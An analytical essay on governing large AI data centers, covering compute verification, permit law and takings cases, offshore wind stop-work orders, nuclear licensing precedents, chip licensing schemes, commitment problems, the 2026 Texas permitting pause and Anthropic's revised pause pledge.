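However, a small error in the inspector's estimate can hide a large training run. The first building at Abilene could perform about 3.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a year, on the assumptions used earlier. If the inspector's estimate could be wrong by 5%, the operator could hide 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the 2025 Senate bill on AI risk evaluation. The estimate for the whole campus would have to be accurate to within 0.4% to rule out a single run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Power meters alone seem unlikely to provide that accuracy, since the same chips draw different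 amounts of power on different jobs.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, examines stronger methods. One is to repeat part of a declared training run. The developer saves copies of the model during training, along with the training data. The inspector randomly picks a stretch of training between two saved copies, reruns it on trusted computers and checks that the result matches. If 5% of the stretches were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. This assumes that a false stretch always fails the check, and researchers still need ways to detect code and data designed to pass it.

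Inspectors could also attach devices to the cables between chips. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so inspectors can use the traffic to check whether the chips are doing what the operator declared. These devices could work with existing chips, though the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. Alternatively, each chip could keep a secure log of its own activity. This would give inspectors the clearest view, but they would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and owners might need to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

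The remaining methods are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence, which all rely on people. They need little new technology, so governments could start using them soon. How well they work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal or convincing those employees are. Baker and colleagues think that any one of their six methods could verify compliance if fully developed, but they expect that evading the technical ones will remain possible until researchers make substantial progress.

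Checks on known data centers also can't find a hidden one or show that the rule itself is adequate. An inspector might confirm that a developer stayed below a limit on training compute or ran the required tests, but the model could still be dangerous because the limit was too high or the tests were poor.

An authority can avoid some of these difficulties by defining violations that are easier to prove. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal a violation in itself. A permit could likewise make missing training records or a disconnected meter a violation. The authority would then have to prove only that the records were missing or the meter was disconnected, rather than what the chips had been doing.

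## Can an approval be taken back once building has begun?

A campus may already be half built when an authority proves a violation or changes its mind. Whether the authority can still stop the project depends partly on the developer's legal rights and partly on what anyone can do with the land, buildings and machines afterwards.

### When a permit becomes a right

A government can normally apply new zoning rules to land someone already owns, but a developer with a *vested right* can legally finish a project under the rules in force when it was approved or begun. In most US states, a developer gains this right by holding a valid permit and spending substantial money in good-faith reliance on it. Some states grant the right sooner. In Washington State, a complete building permit application is enough.

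A lawsuit in Chatham County, North Carolina, concerns how early a developer's vested rights arise. Eco TIP, which plans a data center and cryptocurrency mine in the county, asked officials in 2025 to confirm that zoning allowed the project, so that Duke Energy would reserve electricity for it. The county issued a zoning permit in late October, then adopted a moratorium on data centers. Eco TIP (2026) argues in its complaint that the permit gave it vested rights immediately. The company has spent more than $11 million, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). If Eco TIP wins, the county will have given up its power to change the rules for the project by issuing a permit that the company sought in order to reserve electricity.

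Work on the first phase of a staged project can also create rights to later phases. In *Telimar Homes v. Miller* (1961), a New York appeals court let a developer finish a housing subdivision under the old zoning because it had put in improvements meant for the entire tract, even though it had started building on only one section. A data center developer with permits for two buildings could make a similar argument if it had built a substation for eight. An authority can guard against this by stating in the first permit that the permit gives no right to any later phase and that the developer oversizes shared equipment at its own risk.

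### Breaches and invalid approvals

A vested right doesn't protect a developer that breaks the terms of its permit. The attorney for Uinta County, Wyoming, says the county can't rewrite the Prometheus data center's permit without "some malfeasance". That means the county can't tighten its own limits just because it later decides they were too loose. It can still revoke the permit for a material violation, though the company can contest that at a hearing, WyoFile reported.

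Revocation is also hard to use as a penalty. Courts generally expect an authority to give notice, hold a hearing and respond in proportion to the breach, so a late report would rarely justify closing a multi-billion-dollar site. An authority can more realistically enforce a permit that lists smaller penalties, such as halting work on the next building.

A court can also cancel an approval because the authority made a mistake. In November 2026 a Virginia judge ordered Botetourt County to rescind its performance agreement for a data center and halted related work because the county had broken the state's open-government law. The judge wrote that the law did not excuse even technical violations, according to WVTF's *Judge rules in data center FOIA lawsuit, orders construction halted* (2026). But the county can fix this by holding a proper public hearing, so the project may lose only a few months.

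A September ruling in Imperial County, California, went further. The county had approved a lot merger for a data center of nearly a million square feet without an environmental review. The judge held that the county should first have reviewed the whole project, including the batteries, gas generators and substation. A lawyer for the city of Imperial, which brought the case with the Sierra Club, expects county planners to have to start again, according to KPBS's *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (2026). The county's lawyers did not oppose the judge's tentative ruling, which left the developer to defend the county's decision. The developer said it would seek a new trial and then appeal.

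Both rulings came early enough to matter. If opponents had won after the Imperial County data center was running, the judge would have had to choose between closing it and ordering a study of harm that had already happened.

### When the government has to pay

An authority can sometimes stop a lawful project if it compensates the owner. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A rule that leaves the owner in possession can still count as a *regulatory taking* if it goes too far. If the rule destroys all economic use of the land, the government generally must pay. In most other cases, courts apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978).

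Penn Central owned Grand Central Terminal and wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 stories on top of it. The city refused because the station was a landmark. The Supreme Court considered how much the refusal cost the company, how far it interfered with the expectations behind the company's investment, and the character of the government's action. It ruled against the company because Penn Central could still run the station at a reasonable profit and could transfer its unused building rights to nearby sites.

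The test favors the government when the property has another use. The Court cited earlier cases in which owners lost 75% and 87.5% of their property's value without compensation. Suppose an authority barred AI training in a $3.9 billion building at Abilene but let the owner run finished models for customers. If that cut the building's value by 30%, the owner would lose about $1.2 billion and would probably still have a weak claim.

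The owner's expectations also depend on what the authority told it at the start. A developer that accepts a permit making operation conditional on a later test can hardly claim it expected to operate regardless of the result. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected part of a pesticide maker's claim because the company had submitted its data knowing that the government might disclose it. Later decisions have limited how far this reasoning applies to land, so a written condition helps the authority defend against a claim but doesn't guarantee that it will win.

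A temporary halt isn't automatically a taking either. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court applied the *Penn Central* approach to building bans that lasted 32 months in total. That approach covers most data center moratoriums, which usually last a year or less.

But a small county may give up before a court applies any of these tests. Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year moratorium on May 12, 2026. In its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), the developer RCM Hill said it had spent 16 months and nearly $1 million securing rights to buy more than 800 acres for a 1,235 MW data center. Although it had not yet bought the land, it sought $100 million, according to the law firm K&L Gates (2026). That is about $2,800 for each of the county's roughly 36,000 residents.

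The commissioners rescinded the moratorium in early June to protect taxpayers from potential liability, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). The developer also argued that Texas counties have no authority to impose such a ban, which may have been its stronger argument. Nobody had started building the project when the county dropped the moratorium.

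### Stop-work orders against nearly finished wind farms

The best recent evidence on reversing an approval after construction has begun comes from offshore wind. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered developers to stop building wind farms that the federal government had already approved. The first order, against Empire Wind off New York, ended in May without a court ruling. Officials lifted it after a month of heavy lobbying by lawmakers and diplomats, according to Canary Media's *Revolution Wind’s stop-work order has been lifted. What happens next?*.

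In August the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, part of the Interior Department, stopped Revolution Wind, a $6.2 billion project off Rhode Island. On December 22 it suspended work on all five large wind farms then under construction off the East Coast. The December orders were to last 90 days and cited national security, according to Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts* (2026). Every developer that went to court won a preliminary injunction, which let it resume work while the case continued:

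| Project | Work stopped | Progress at the time | Injunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution Wind | August 22, 2025 | 80% complete | September 22, 2025 |
| Revolution Wind | December 22, 2025 | Nearly 90% complete | January 12, 2026 |
| Empire Wind | December 22, 2025 | Over 60% complete | January 2026 |
| Coastal Virginia | December 22, 2025 | Under construction | January 2026 |
| Vineyard Wind 1 | December 22, 2025 | Already supplying power | January 2026 |
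| Sunrise Wind | December 22, 2025 | 45% complete | February 2, 2026 |

To get an injunction, a developer must show that it will probably win the case and that waiting for the final ruling would do it irreparable harm. Money already spent helps show that harm. Saving Seafood reported that Judge Royce Lamberth considered how far Revolution Wind had relied on its federal approval at the September hearing. The delay was costing $2.3 million a day, or about $71 million for the month, roughly 1% of the project's cost. The greater danger was losing a specialized ship that would not be available again until at least 2028.

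The government lost on the first part because it gave poor reasons. Lamberth called the August order "the height of arbitrary and capricious", according to E&E News' *Judge overturns stop-work order for Revolution Wind*. In the December cases, the judges could read the government's classified report but did not find that it justified stopping construction, according to NRDC's *Courts Blow Back the Trump Administration’s Offshore Wind Freeze*. NRDC is an environmental group that supports the projects. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm, counts four judges in three jurisdictions, appointed by presidents of both parties, so the result doesn't look like one judge's view.

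These rulings don't establish that a nearly finished project is safe from reversal. Sunrise Wind was 45% complete and won the same relief as Revolution Wind, which was nearly 90% complete. Sunrise Wind had already spent $7 billion, according to JURIST's *US judge allows wind-power project off New York coast to progress* (2026). All the projects had begun construction, so the cases don't show how a court would treat one that had not. The government also wasn't enforcing a condition that the developers had accepted. If a permit required a radar test before operation and the wind farm failed it, the government would have a much better case.

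The administration has since tried a different approach. On October 9, 2026, it asked a court to send Revolution Wind's approval back to the Interior Department for review, after the developer had installed the last turbine, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Asks Court to Let It Re-Evaluate Revolution Wind's COP*. Moritz reports in *Offshore Revolution Wind development is now fully operational* that the wind farm reached full commercial operation that month and that the request was still pending in early November.

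The Trump administration made similar requests about three offshore wind projects that had approvals but had not started construction, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Targets Fourth Offshore Wind Project for Remand*. Those cases could show whether reversal is easier before building starts. Their developers can't cite a half-built wind farm as a reason to keep the approvals, but they have spent years on planning and permits.

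The government has also agreed to $4 billion in buyout settlements with offshore wind developers, and regulatory uncertainty has driven major international companies to freeze or leave US projects, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Renews Battle to Upend US Offshore Wind-Farm Developments* (2026). An authority can therefore slow an industry down even if it loses every early ruling. Data center investors would presumably also freeze or leave projects if approval conditions seemed to change without warning.

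### What can be used again

Even a lawful reversal only stops what happens next. How much the owner can recover, and how much of the harm the authority can still prevent, varies from one part of a campus to another:

| Part of the campus | Another use | Can it be moved? | What stopping cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Factory, warehouse or another data center | No | Grading, paving and lost habitat |
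| Building | Another computing tenant | No | Most of the construction cost |
| Power equipment | Other customers on the same grid | Transformers and generators, but not lines | Pollution already emitted |
| Chips | Almost any AI work | Yes, subject to export rules | Models already trained on them |
| Trained model | Many tasks | It can be copied almost anywhere | Copies outside the developer's control |

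The building is harder to reuse than the land. A data hall has heavy floors, large cooling systems and far more electrical capacity than a warehouse needs, so a developer would lose much of its investment by converting the hall to another use. Some of the electrical equipment can be moved to other sites, such as the borrowed transformers at Abilene and xAI's trailer-mounted turbines.

Chips can be resold, but they lose value quickly. If a building holds $2 billion of computers that last five years, a dispute that keeps them idle for a year costs the owner about $400 million. The owner may therefore want to sell them before a court reaches a final decision.

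Switching the site off is easy by comparison. The emergency disconnection equipment that Texas requires could cut power to a whole campus within minutes. An authority could use the same kind of switch to enforce a permit, if it had the legal power and an order that a judge would not suspend.

A trained model is the hardest part to take back. If the only copies are on the developer's own servers, the developer can withdraw the model from customers in minutes and delete it later. But a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which someone with a 10-gigabit connection could copy in about 13 minutes. Once the developer has published the weights, or a thief has taken them, closing the data center won't get them back.

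### A separate license to run a reactor

Nuclear regulators have long had to decide what to do with an expensive plant that may not be safe to run. For most of the industry's history, an American utility needed a *construction permit* to build a reactor and an *operating license* to run it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or its predecessor issued the permit based on a preliminary design and the license based on the finished plant. The utility built at its own risk, because having the permit did not guarantee that it would get the license.

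Costs can rise sharply after a construction permit is granted, as they did at the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced the project in 1965 at an estimated cost of $65 million to $75 million. When it got its construction permit in 1973, it expected to spend $560 million. The final cost was $5.6 billion, including $2 billion in interest, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Long Island Power Authority Staff Study* (1996). LILCO blamed most of the increase on changing federal safety requirements.

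Federal rules also required a plan for evacuating the surrounding area. The NRC had tightened those rules in 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island, when Shoreham had been under construction for seven years. Suffolk County withdrew from the planning in 1983, the year LILCO finished major construction.

In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) run its Shoreham reactor at up to 5% of capacity. Even a low-power test would contaminate the reactor with radioactivity and make the plant much more expensive to dismantle. LILCO went ahead that August because its managers thought they would probably get a full license and that further delay would only add to the cost. The NRC granted the license in April 1989, after approving an evacuation plan without the county's participation, but by then LILCO had agreed with the state never to operate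 the plant. Public opposition had grown after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and the state had created the Long Island Power Authority to close Shoreham.

The bill went mostly to people who had no part in the decision:

| Cost | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Construction costs blamed on management errors | $1.4bn | Shareholders |
| Remaining construction costs | $4.2bn | Electricity customers, over 40 years |
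| Closure, decommissioning and property costs | $965m | Electricity customers |

Customers therefore paid almost four-fifths of the total. In 1994 Shoreham added $424 to the average household's electricity bills, nearly a third of what the household paid for electricity that year. The authority considered turning the site into a gas-fired power plant or a ferry terminal but did neither. Newsday reported that the authority bought the plant for $1, has no plans for the main building, and expected to finish paying off debt from its 1998 takeover of LILCO in 2026. Much of the older debt in that takeover came from Shoreham.

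The two-step process let the authorities refuse a finished plant but made doing so extremely expensive. They could have reduced the loss by settling the evacuation plan before LILCO built most of the plant, and by delaying the low-power test until they had agreed whether the plant would ever run. An AI safety test can have the same side effect, because a developer has to train a dangerous model before anyone can test it, and once it exists, someone can steal it.

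### Agreeing on the tests before construction

In 1989 the NRC created the *combined license*, a different route that gives permission to build and operate a plant in one decision before construction. The license lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the utility must carry out, and the criteria for passing each one. The NRC must find that the finished plant has met all the criteria before the utility can load fuel. Anyone who asks for a hearing at that stage has to show that the plant has missed, or will miss, one of the criteria, and can't reopen the question of whether the plant should exist.

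Unit 3 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia was the first reactor to complete this process. It got its license in 2012 and had to meet about 400 criteria. The NRC made its finding in August 2022, and the reactor began commercial operation in July 2023. The process doesn't protect a utility from its own costs. Two reactors in South Carolina had the same kind of license when their owners abandoned them in 2017, after spending about $9 billion.

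The final check comes just before fuel is loaded, the step that is hardest to reverse, since an unfueled reactor is not yet radioactive. Investors also have more certainty, because they know from the start what the plant has to achieve. But the regulator gives up some of its freedom to respond to what it learns during construction, which took a decade at Vogtle.

A combined license would suit the physical parts of a data center well. An authority could approve a campus on condition that its pollution controls, computing meters and shutdown switches work, and inspectors could check each one before the first computers start. A combined license would suit the AI models poorly, because some safety tests written in 2026 would probably be irrelevant by 2029, yet a developer that passed them all could still claim a right to proceed.

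### Chips that need a renewed license

Engineers have proposed making permission to use a chip expire, so that no one has to close a building. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes *offline licensing*, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid digital license. This license is a small file, separate from the government's permission to export the chip.

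In this scheme, a meter inside the chip counts the chip's work, for example in clock cycles, and the license sets how much work the chip may do. When the chip reaches that limit, a throttling mechanism shuts it down or slows it until the operator installs a new license.

The issuer signs each license with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature against a matching public key stored in memory that the chip's owner can't alter. Each license names one chip, so the operator can't use it on another. A serial number that rises with each renewal stops the operator from reusing an old license. The licenses are called "offline" because the chip can check all this without an internet connection.

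The amount of work each license allows determines how quickly the authority can stop a site. If the authority refused further renewals just after the chips in the complete Abilene campus had received licenses for 30 days of full use, the chips could still finish about 21 training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, at 34 hours each. One-day licenses would expire before the chips could finish a single run.

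Shorter licenses make the issuer's mistakes more expensive, though. A fault that delayed renewals by a day and stopped the whole campus would waste about $17 million, based on Epoch AI's cost estimate and a five-year life. An operator could hold a small reserve of licenses to cover such failures, but it could also use them to keep training after a refusal.

Parts of the technology for licensing AI chips already exist. Many computers check a digital signature before they start, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers buy a license to unlock. But O'Gara and colleagues call research on licensing for AI chips "nascent". They leave open what the chip should measure, how an issuer could serve hundreds of thousands of chips, and whether existing security features could withstand an owner's attempts to defeat them.

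That last problem is difficult because most chip security assumes that the attacker is an outsider, but here the attacker may be the owner, who has physical access to the chip and plenty of time. The owner could tamper with the meter or bypass the throttling mechanism. It wouldn't have to succeed with every chip, because unlocking just 1% of the computing power at Abilene could let it reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 142 days.

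The mechanism could also create a new weakness. Anyone who stole the issuer's secret key could license any chip in the system, and an attacker who disabled the issuer could eventually disrupt hospitals and banks that rely on the same chips. Nvidia made a related objection in August 2025, arguing that kill switches in chips would help hackers and hostile governments.

Foreign buyers have another reason for distrust, because the issuer could refuse renewals for reasons unrelated to safety. A government in the Gulf might accept an American license for each shipment but not a monthly American decision on whether its data centers may run. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A buyer with these worries might choose less powerful chips from another supplier.

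O'Gara and colleagues suggest studying systems with several issuers. If a chip needed signatures from both the United States and China, either government could stop it, which might help them enforce a pause. If one signature from either was enough, a government could not shut down the other's data centers, but it also could not enforce a pause alone. Both versions would work only on new chips designed for them, so they would not affect the chips already in Abilene.

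### Which gates leave a way back?

The amount a developer has spent is a poor guide to how much a refusal would cost it. For one building at Abilene, the choice of gate would look roughly like this:

| Gate | Spent by then | What the owner can do after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | Land and planning | Sell the land or build something else |
| Before grid power | Up to $1.9bn | Very little without its own power plant |
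| Before chips arrive | About $1.9bn | Look for another tenant or another chip supplier |
| Before a large training run | About $3.9bn | Run existing models for customers |

A condition unrelated to power is hardest to defend at the approval stage just before the data center connects to the grid. By then the owner has paid for the building and can do almost nothing with it if the connection is refused. That gives the owner its strongest claim to irreparable harm, and a judge would probably be sympathetic. A requirement that the substation work is easier to defend, because the developer can usually fix the problem and nobody gains from connecting a faulty substation.

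An approval gate before a large training run comes later, after much more spending, but its decisions are easier to reverse. If the authority refuses the run, the computers still have other uses, so the owner has a weaker takings claim under *Penn Central*. The authority can also allow the run later without anyone having to rebuild. However, it is difficult to know what the chips are doing. Renewable licenses would not solve this either, since a chip can use the same number of clock cycles to train a model or to answer questions.

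An authority keeps the most freedom over land and buildings by approving a small first phase, stating that this approval creates no right to the next phase, and making sure that the shared equipment is useful at that size. However, nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so any test that could block their release has to come first.

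## Will the authority keep to its own conditions?

Testing a model before its release helps only if the authority acts on a bad result. By then the developer may have spent billions, and the authority may have reasons to grant approval that it lacked when it set the condition. Economists call this a *commitment problem*, in which someone announces a rule that they will later have a reason to break, so others do not believe it.

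Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, and it can announce that it will never pay for dams or levees to protect them. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the money. People who expect this will build there, and the government will end up paying to protect their houses. Each of its decisions is sensible at the time, yet the result is worse than if it could not have changed its mind.

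Investors have the opposite fear, which Raymond Vernon described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies. A government that wants a foreign company to open a mine offers generous terms, because the company can still go elsewhere. Once the company has sunk its money into the mine, the government can raise taxes or rewrite the contract. Vernon called this the *obsolescing bargain*. A company that expects this may refuse to invest, even in a mine that would have benefited both sides.

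### A campus that nobody should build

Suppose a campus would yield $30 billion over its life, cost $20 billion to build and do $15 billion of expected harm to other people. An authority that counts all of this would refuse permission, because approval would lose a net $5 billion. But if the developer has already built the campus, the $20 billion is gone whatever the authority decides, so letting the campus run gains a net $15 billion.

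The developer can expect to profit from building even if it isn't certain that the authority will give in. If it keeps the whole yield and bears none of the harm, it makes $10 billion when it gets permission to run and loses $20 billion when it doesn't. Building is then profitable on average as long as the chance of refusal is below one in three.

Stages can make the refusal believable again. If the campus has four separate stages, each yields $7.5 billion, costs $5 billion and does $3.75 billion of harm. The authority loses $1.25 billion by approving any stage that the developer hasn't built, however many are already running. A developer that built the first stage without permission might still get to run it, but could expect the authority to refuse the second.

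This works only if the stages really are separate. Suppose that $12 billion of the $20 billion pays for shared equipment, such as a power plant sized for the whole campus, and that the developer buys it first. Each stage then costs only another $2 billion, so the authority gains by approving it:

| Decision | Calculation ($bn) | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the whole campus before construction | 30 − 20 − 15 | −5 |
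| Let the finished campus run | 30 − 15 | +15 |
| Approve one separate stage before construction | 7.5 − 5 − 3.75 | −1.25 |
| Let one finished stage run | 7.5 − 3.75 | +3.75 |
| Approve one stage after the shared equipment is in place | 7.5 − 2 − 3.75 | +1.75 |

The four approvals together gain $7 billion, but the shared equipment cost $12 billion, so the campus loses $5 billion overall. With these numbers, the authority cannot credibly refuse the later stages once the shared equipment costs more than $5 billion, a quarter of the budget.

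At Abilene, the shared equipment seems to cost much less than a quarter of the campus's total. Lancium's price for a large substation, $155 million, is about 0.5% of Epoch AI's cost estimate for the complete campus. The gas plant adds to that, but most of the money goes into individual buildings and their computers. But contracts could also commit money early, as shared equipment does. If a developer has agreed to buy chips for all eight buildings and would pay heavily to cancel, it has committed much of the cost of the eighth building before the first one opens.

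An authority that expects many more applications has another reason to enforce its conditions. Closing the finished campus loses $15 billion, but each harmful campus this deters saves $5 billion, so deterring three makes up the loss. But a politician who faces an election in a few months would take the blame for the idle campus, while most of the benefit would come under a successor.

The fear that Vernon described can prevent a worthwhile campus from being built. If the expected harm were only $5 billion, the campus would have a net benefit of $5 billion, counting everyone affected. But a developer that expected the state to add more than $10 billion in new taxes or charges after construction would not build it.

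Texas has given developers some reason for this fear. In 2015 Governor Greg Abbott signed a law that exempts large data centers from sales tax on eligible purchases for 20 years. Mesa (2026) reports in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* that Abbott said in June 2026 that the state must end the exemption, and that 23 state senators now back a repeal bill. If the repeal covers existing campuses, their owners will lose part of the deal they relied on when they invested.

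### The pause in Texas

Abbott, a Republican, still called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" in November 2025. By the following summer, rural communities were fighting new data centers and the power lines that would serve them. Webb (2026) reported in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* that a poll put him one point ahead of his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa.

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Abbott ordered the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT to audit the data centers in the connection queue, and halted new connections until the audit was complete. The queue then stood at 474 GW. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists what developers had to disclose: public subsidies, electricity and water use, measures to protect neighbors, and ownership. It sets no limits on any of these, such as a cap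 on water use.

Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott halts Texas data center approvals* (2026) reports that the Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, hoped the audit would separate responsible companies from the rest without delaying them unnecessarily. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, pointed out that Abbott had given no timeline and asked him to call a special session to pass a real moratorium. Hinojosa said that Abbott's pause "could be for one day".

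ERCOT officials said on August 14 that the audit would take several months and cover 250 to 300 of the more than 1,800 projects in the queue. The audited projects account for about 200 GW of demand. Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* that ERCOT had already planned to check these projects in its first batch study, so the order mainly moved the checks forward and added questions. Within weeks of the order, Abbott announced that several big companies would comply with his standards, Texas Standard reported.

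On September 21 Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. He wrote to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) that data centers must complete audits by ERCOT and the Texas Water Development Board, and that "until they do, TCEQ will issue no permits", as Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*. The letter also required data centers to pay for all their electrical infrastructure and to lower household electricity bills, according to ABC13's *TCEQ resumes data center permits before ordered review is completed*. An official reviewing a single air permit application has no way to check how the data center would affect household bills.

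### Approvals during the pause

The day after Abbott's letter, TCEQ mailed notices of preliminary approval for three large projects. By October 19, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, a group that monitors the oil and gas industry, had counted 35 actions that moved data centers forward. Truthout's *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Greg Abbott Ordered a Pause* (2026) gives the breakdown:

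- 14 permits that TCEQ fast-tracked or assigned to engineers
- 11 approvals for managing stormwater on construction sites, including one for Crusoe's campus in Abilene
- 7 certifications of emissions estimates
- 3 public notices

Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause applied to approving permits, not to processing them, and that TCEQ had approved none. The agency said its computer system had issued the stormwater approvals automatically and that these approvals didn't allow anyone to operate a data center. Kathryn Guerra of Public Citizen, who used to work at TCEQ, answered that the approvals gave developers legal authority to start building, according to Marfa Public Radio's *TCEQ closes online permitting system* (2026). Both descriptions are accurate, because a developer needs a stormwater approval before it can clear an acre or more and needs other permits later to run generators.

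Guerra says she warned TCEQ about the approvals at a public meeting on October 7. On October 19, TCEQ still denied issuing any permits, according to Texas Public Radio's *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits* (2026). Two days later, the agency confirmed that it had suspended approvals and closed its online filing system so that staff could read each application on paper. FracTracker researcher Sam Law estimated that the 17 suspended approvals covered 5.2 square miles, according to Texas Public Radio's *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged* (2026).

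Some developers kept building during the suspension. The Houston Chronicle compared TCEQ's records with satellite images of 14 projects and found that work had progressed at at least six. *The data center pause is officially over*, an Off the Kuff blog post that quotes the Chronicle's review, describes a $10 billion campus in Hall County where work continued after TCEQ had notified the developers of the suspension. The operators say they followed the agency's orders, and some say the agency allowed them to continue.

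These problems arose from poor administration, and a determined governor could have fixed most of them. The way the pause ended is better evidence about whether an authority will keep to its own conditions.

### The restart after the election

Abbott lost to Hinojosa on November 3. Two days later ERCOT reported replies from 433 of the 465 projects it had questioned. On November 13 Abbott's staff wrote to TCEQ that the agency should resume permitting because ERCOT had gathered enough information. TCEQ had resumed by November 16.

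One of the first approvals went to SpaceX for a 35-turbine gas plant with about 750 MW of capacity. The plant would power a proposed $24 billion data center at Starbase, the company's base in South Texas. ERCOT told ABC13 that it would not complete the audit until December 10.

The condition had therefore changed. In September Abbott had required completed audits, but in November his office considered it enough that ERCOT had finished collecting answers. The change was arguably reasonable, because the pause was meant to get information that developers had not provided, and 93% of the projects had now replied. Developers also can't control how long ERCOT takes to write its report. TCEQ said it would evaluate applications under all applicable state and federal laws.

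But ERCOT had said only that the replies were enough for "a statistically meaningful analysis", according to La Nación. A good sample can describe the industry without showing whether a particular project meets the governor's standards, and 32 projects had not replied. Many of the replies also lacked detail. In preliminary findings ERCOT sent to ABC13, 63% of the medium-sized projects could not say whether they would supply their own power, and 70% could not answer questions about their effect on the community.

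TCEQ mentioned only ERCOT's information in its explanation, although the September letter also required the Water Development Board's audit. ABC13 asked whether the new permits, including the one at Starbase, met the letter's requirements, but had received no answer when it published its report.

It isn't clear who made the decision. TCEQ's spokesperson said the grid operator had notified the agency, according to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*. But the Houston Chronicle obtained a letter from Abbott's staff.

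Critics believe that Abbott paused permits to win votes and no longer needed the pause after the election. Hinojosa's campaign website had predicted that he would lift it on November 4, and he lifted it nine days later. The timing supports the critics but doesn't prove them right, because ERCOT's update arrived that same week and ERCOT had said in August that the audit would take several months. The stronger criticism is that Abbott dropped part of his own condition without public notice, less than four weeks before ERCOT was due to meet it.

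Sunk costs probably had little to do with the restart, since the SpaceX data center was still a proposal. If the critics are right, the pause had become less useful to the politician who ordered it. This is still a commitment problem, because developers who expected the pause to end after the election had little reason to change their plans.

### What the next governor can promise

Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and has promised a moratorium on new data center permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. Developers are rushing to get approvals before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times. They had about nine weeks from the day TCEQ resumed permitting.

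Some of those approvals may outlast the moratorium, because courts often protect a developer that has started building under a valid permit. Nancy Sims, a political scientist at the University of Houston, expects a moratorium to apply only to new projects, according to La Nación's *Antes de que asuma Hinojosa*.

Hinojosa's moratorium would depend on a condition she doesn't control. The legislature convenes on January 12, but laws passed in the spring generally take effect on September 1, so if she waited for them, her moratorium would have to last more than seven months. She could end it early with a letter, as Abbott did. Since the election she has told businesses that she does not hate data centers, only the way they take advantage of Texas. But analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen think the permits issued since Abbott's defeat will make her supporters demand a firm stand, lowering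 the odds of an early deal with developers.

The November restart applied to environmental permits, not the August halt on grid connections. The utility commission plans to discuss ERCOT's findings on December 17. Meanwhile, Denton's city council has unanimously approved a 90-day halt on new data centers while it rewrites its rules, and Fort Worth is considering one, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*.

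### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies have the same difficulty keeping promises about their own conduct. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

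Anthropic's main reason for replacing the pledge was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because companies with weaker safeguards would continue and set the pace. It also argued that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has become dangerous, and that governments had been slow to regulate. The company now publishes safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models instead.

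The argument about competitors is serious. In Gan's model of three labs, when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only partly, so a pause by one lab improves safety much less than a joint pause. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when a pause was a distant possibility. By 2026, models were much stronger and rivals were larger, so keeping the pledge could have hurt the company far more. Those who relied on the pledge learned that the company could rewrite it without anyone else's agreement.

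In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must improve AI more slowly. He committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*. This promise is easier to keep than a promise to pause, because it doesn't require Anthropic to fall behind anyone. It also achieves less because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, outside evaluators can currently examine an AI company's work and warn about it but can't stop it.

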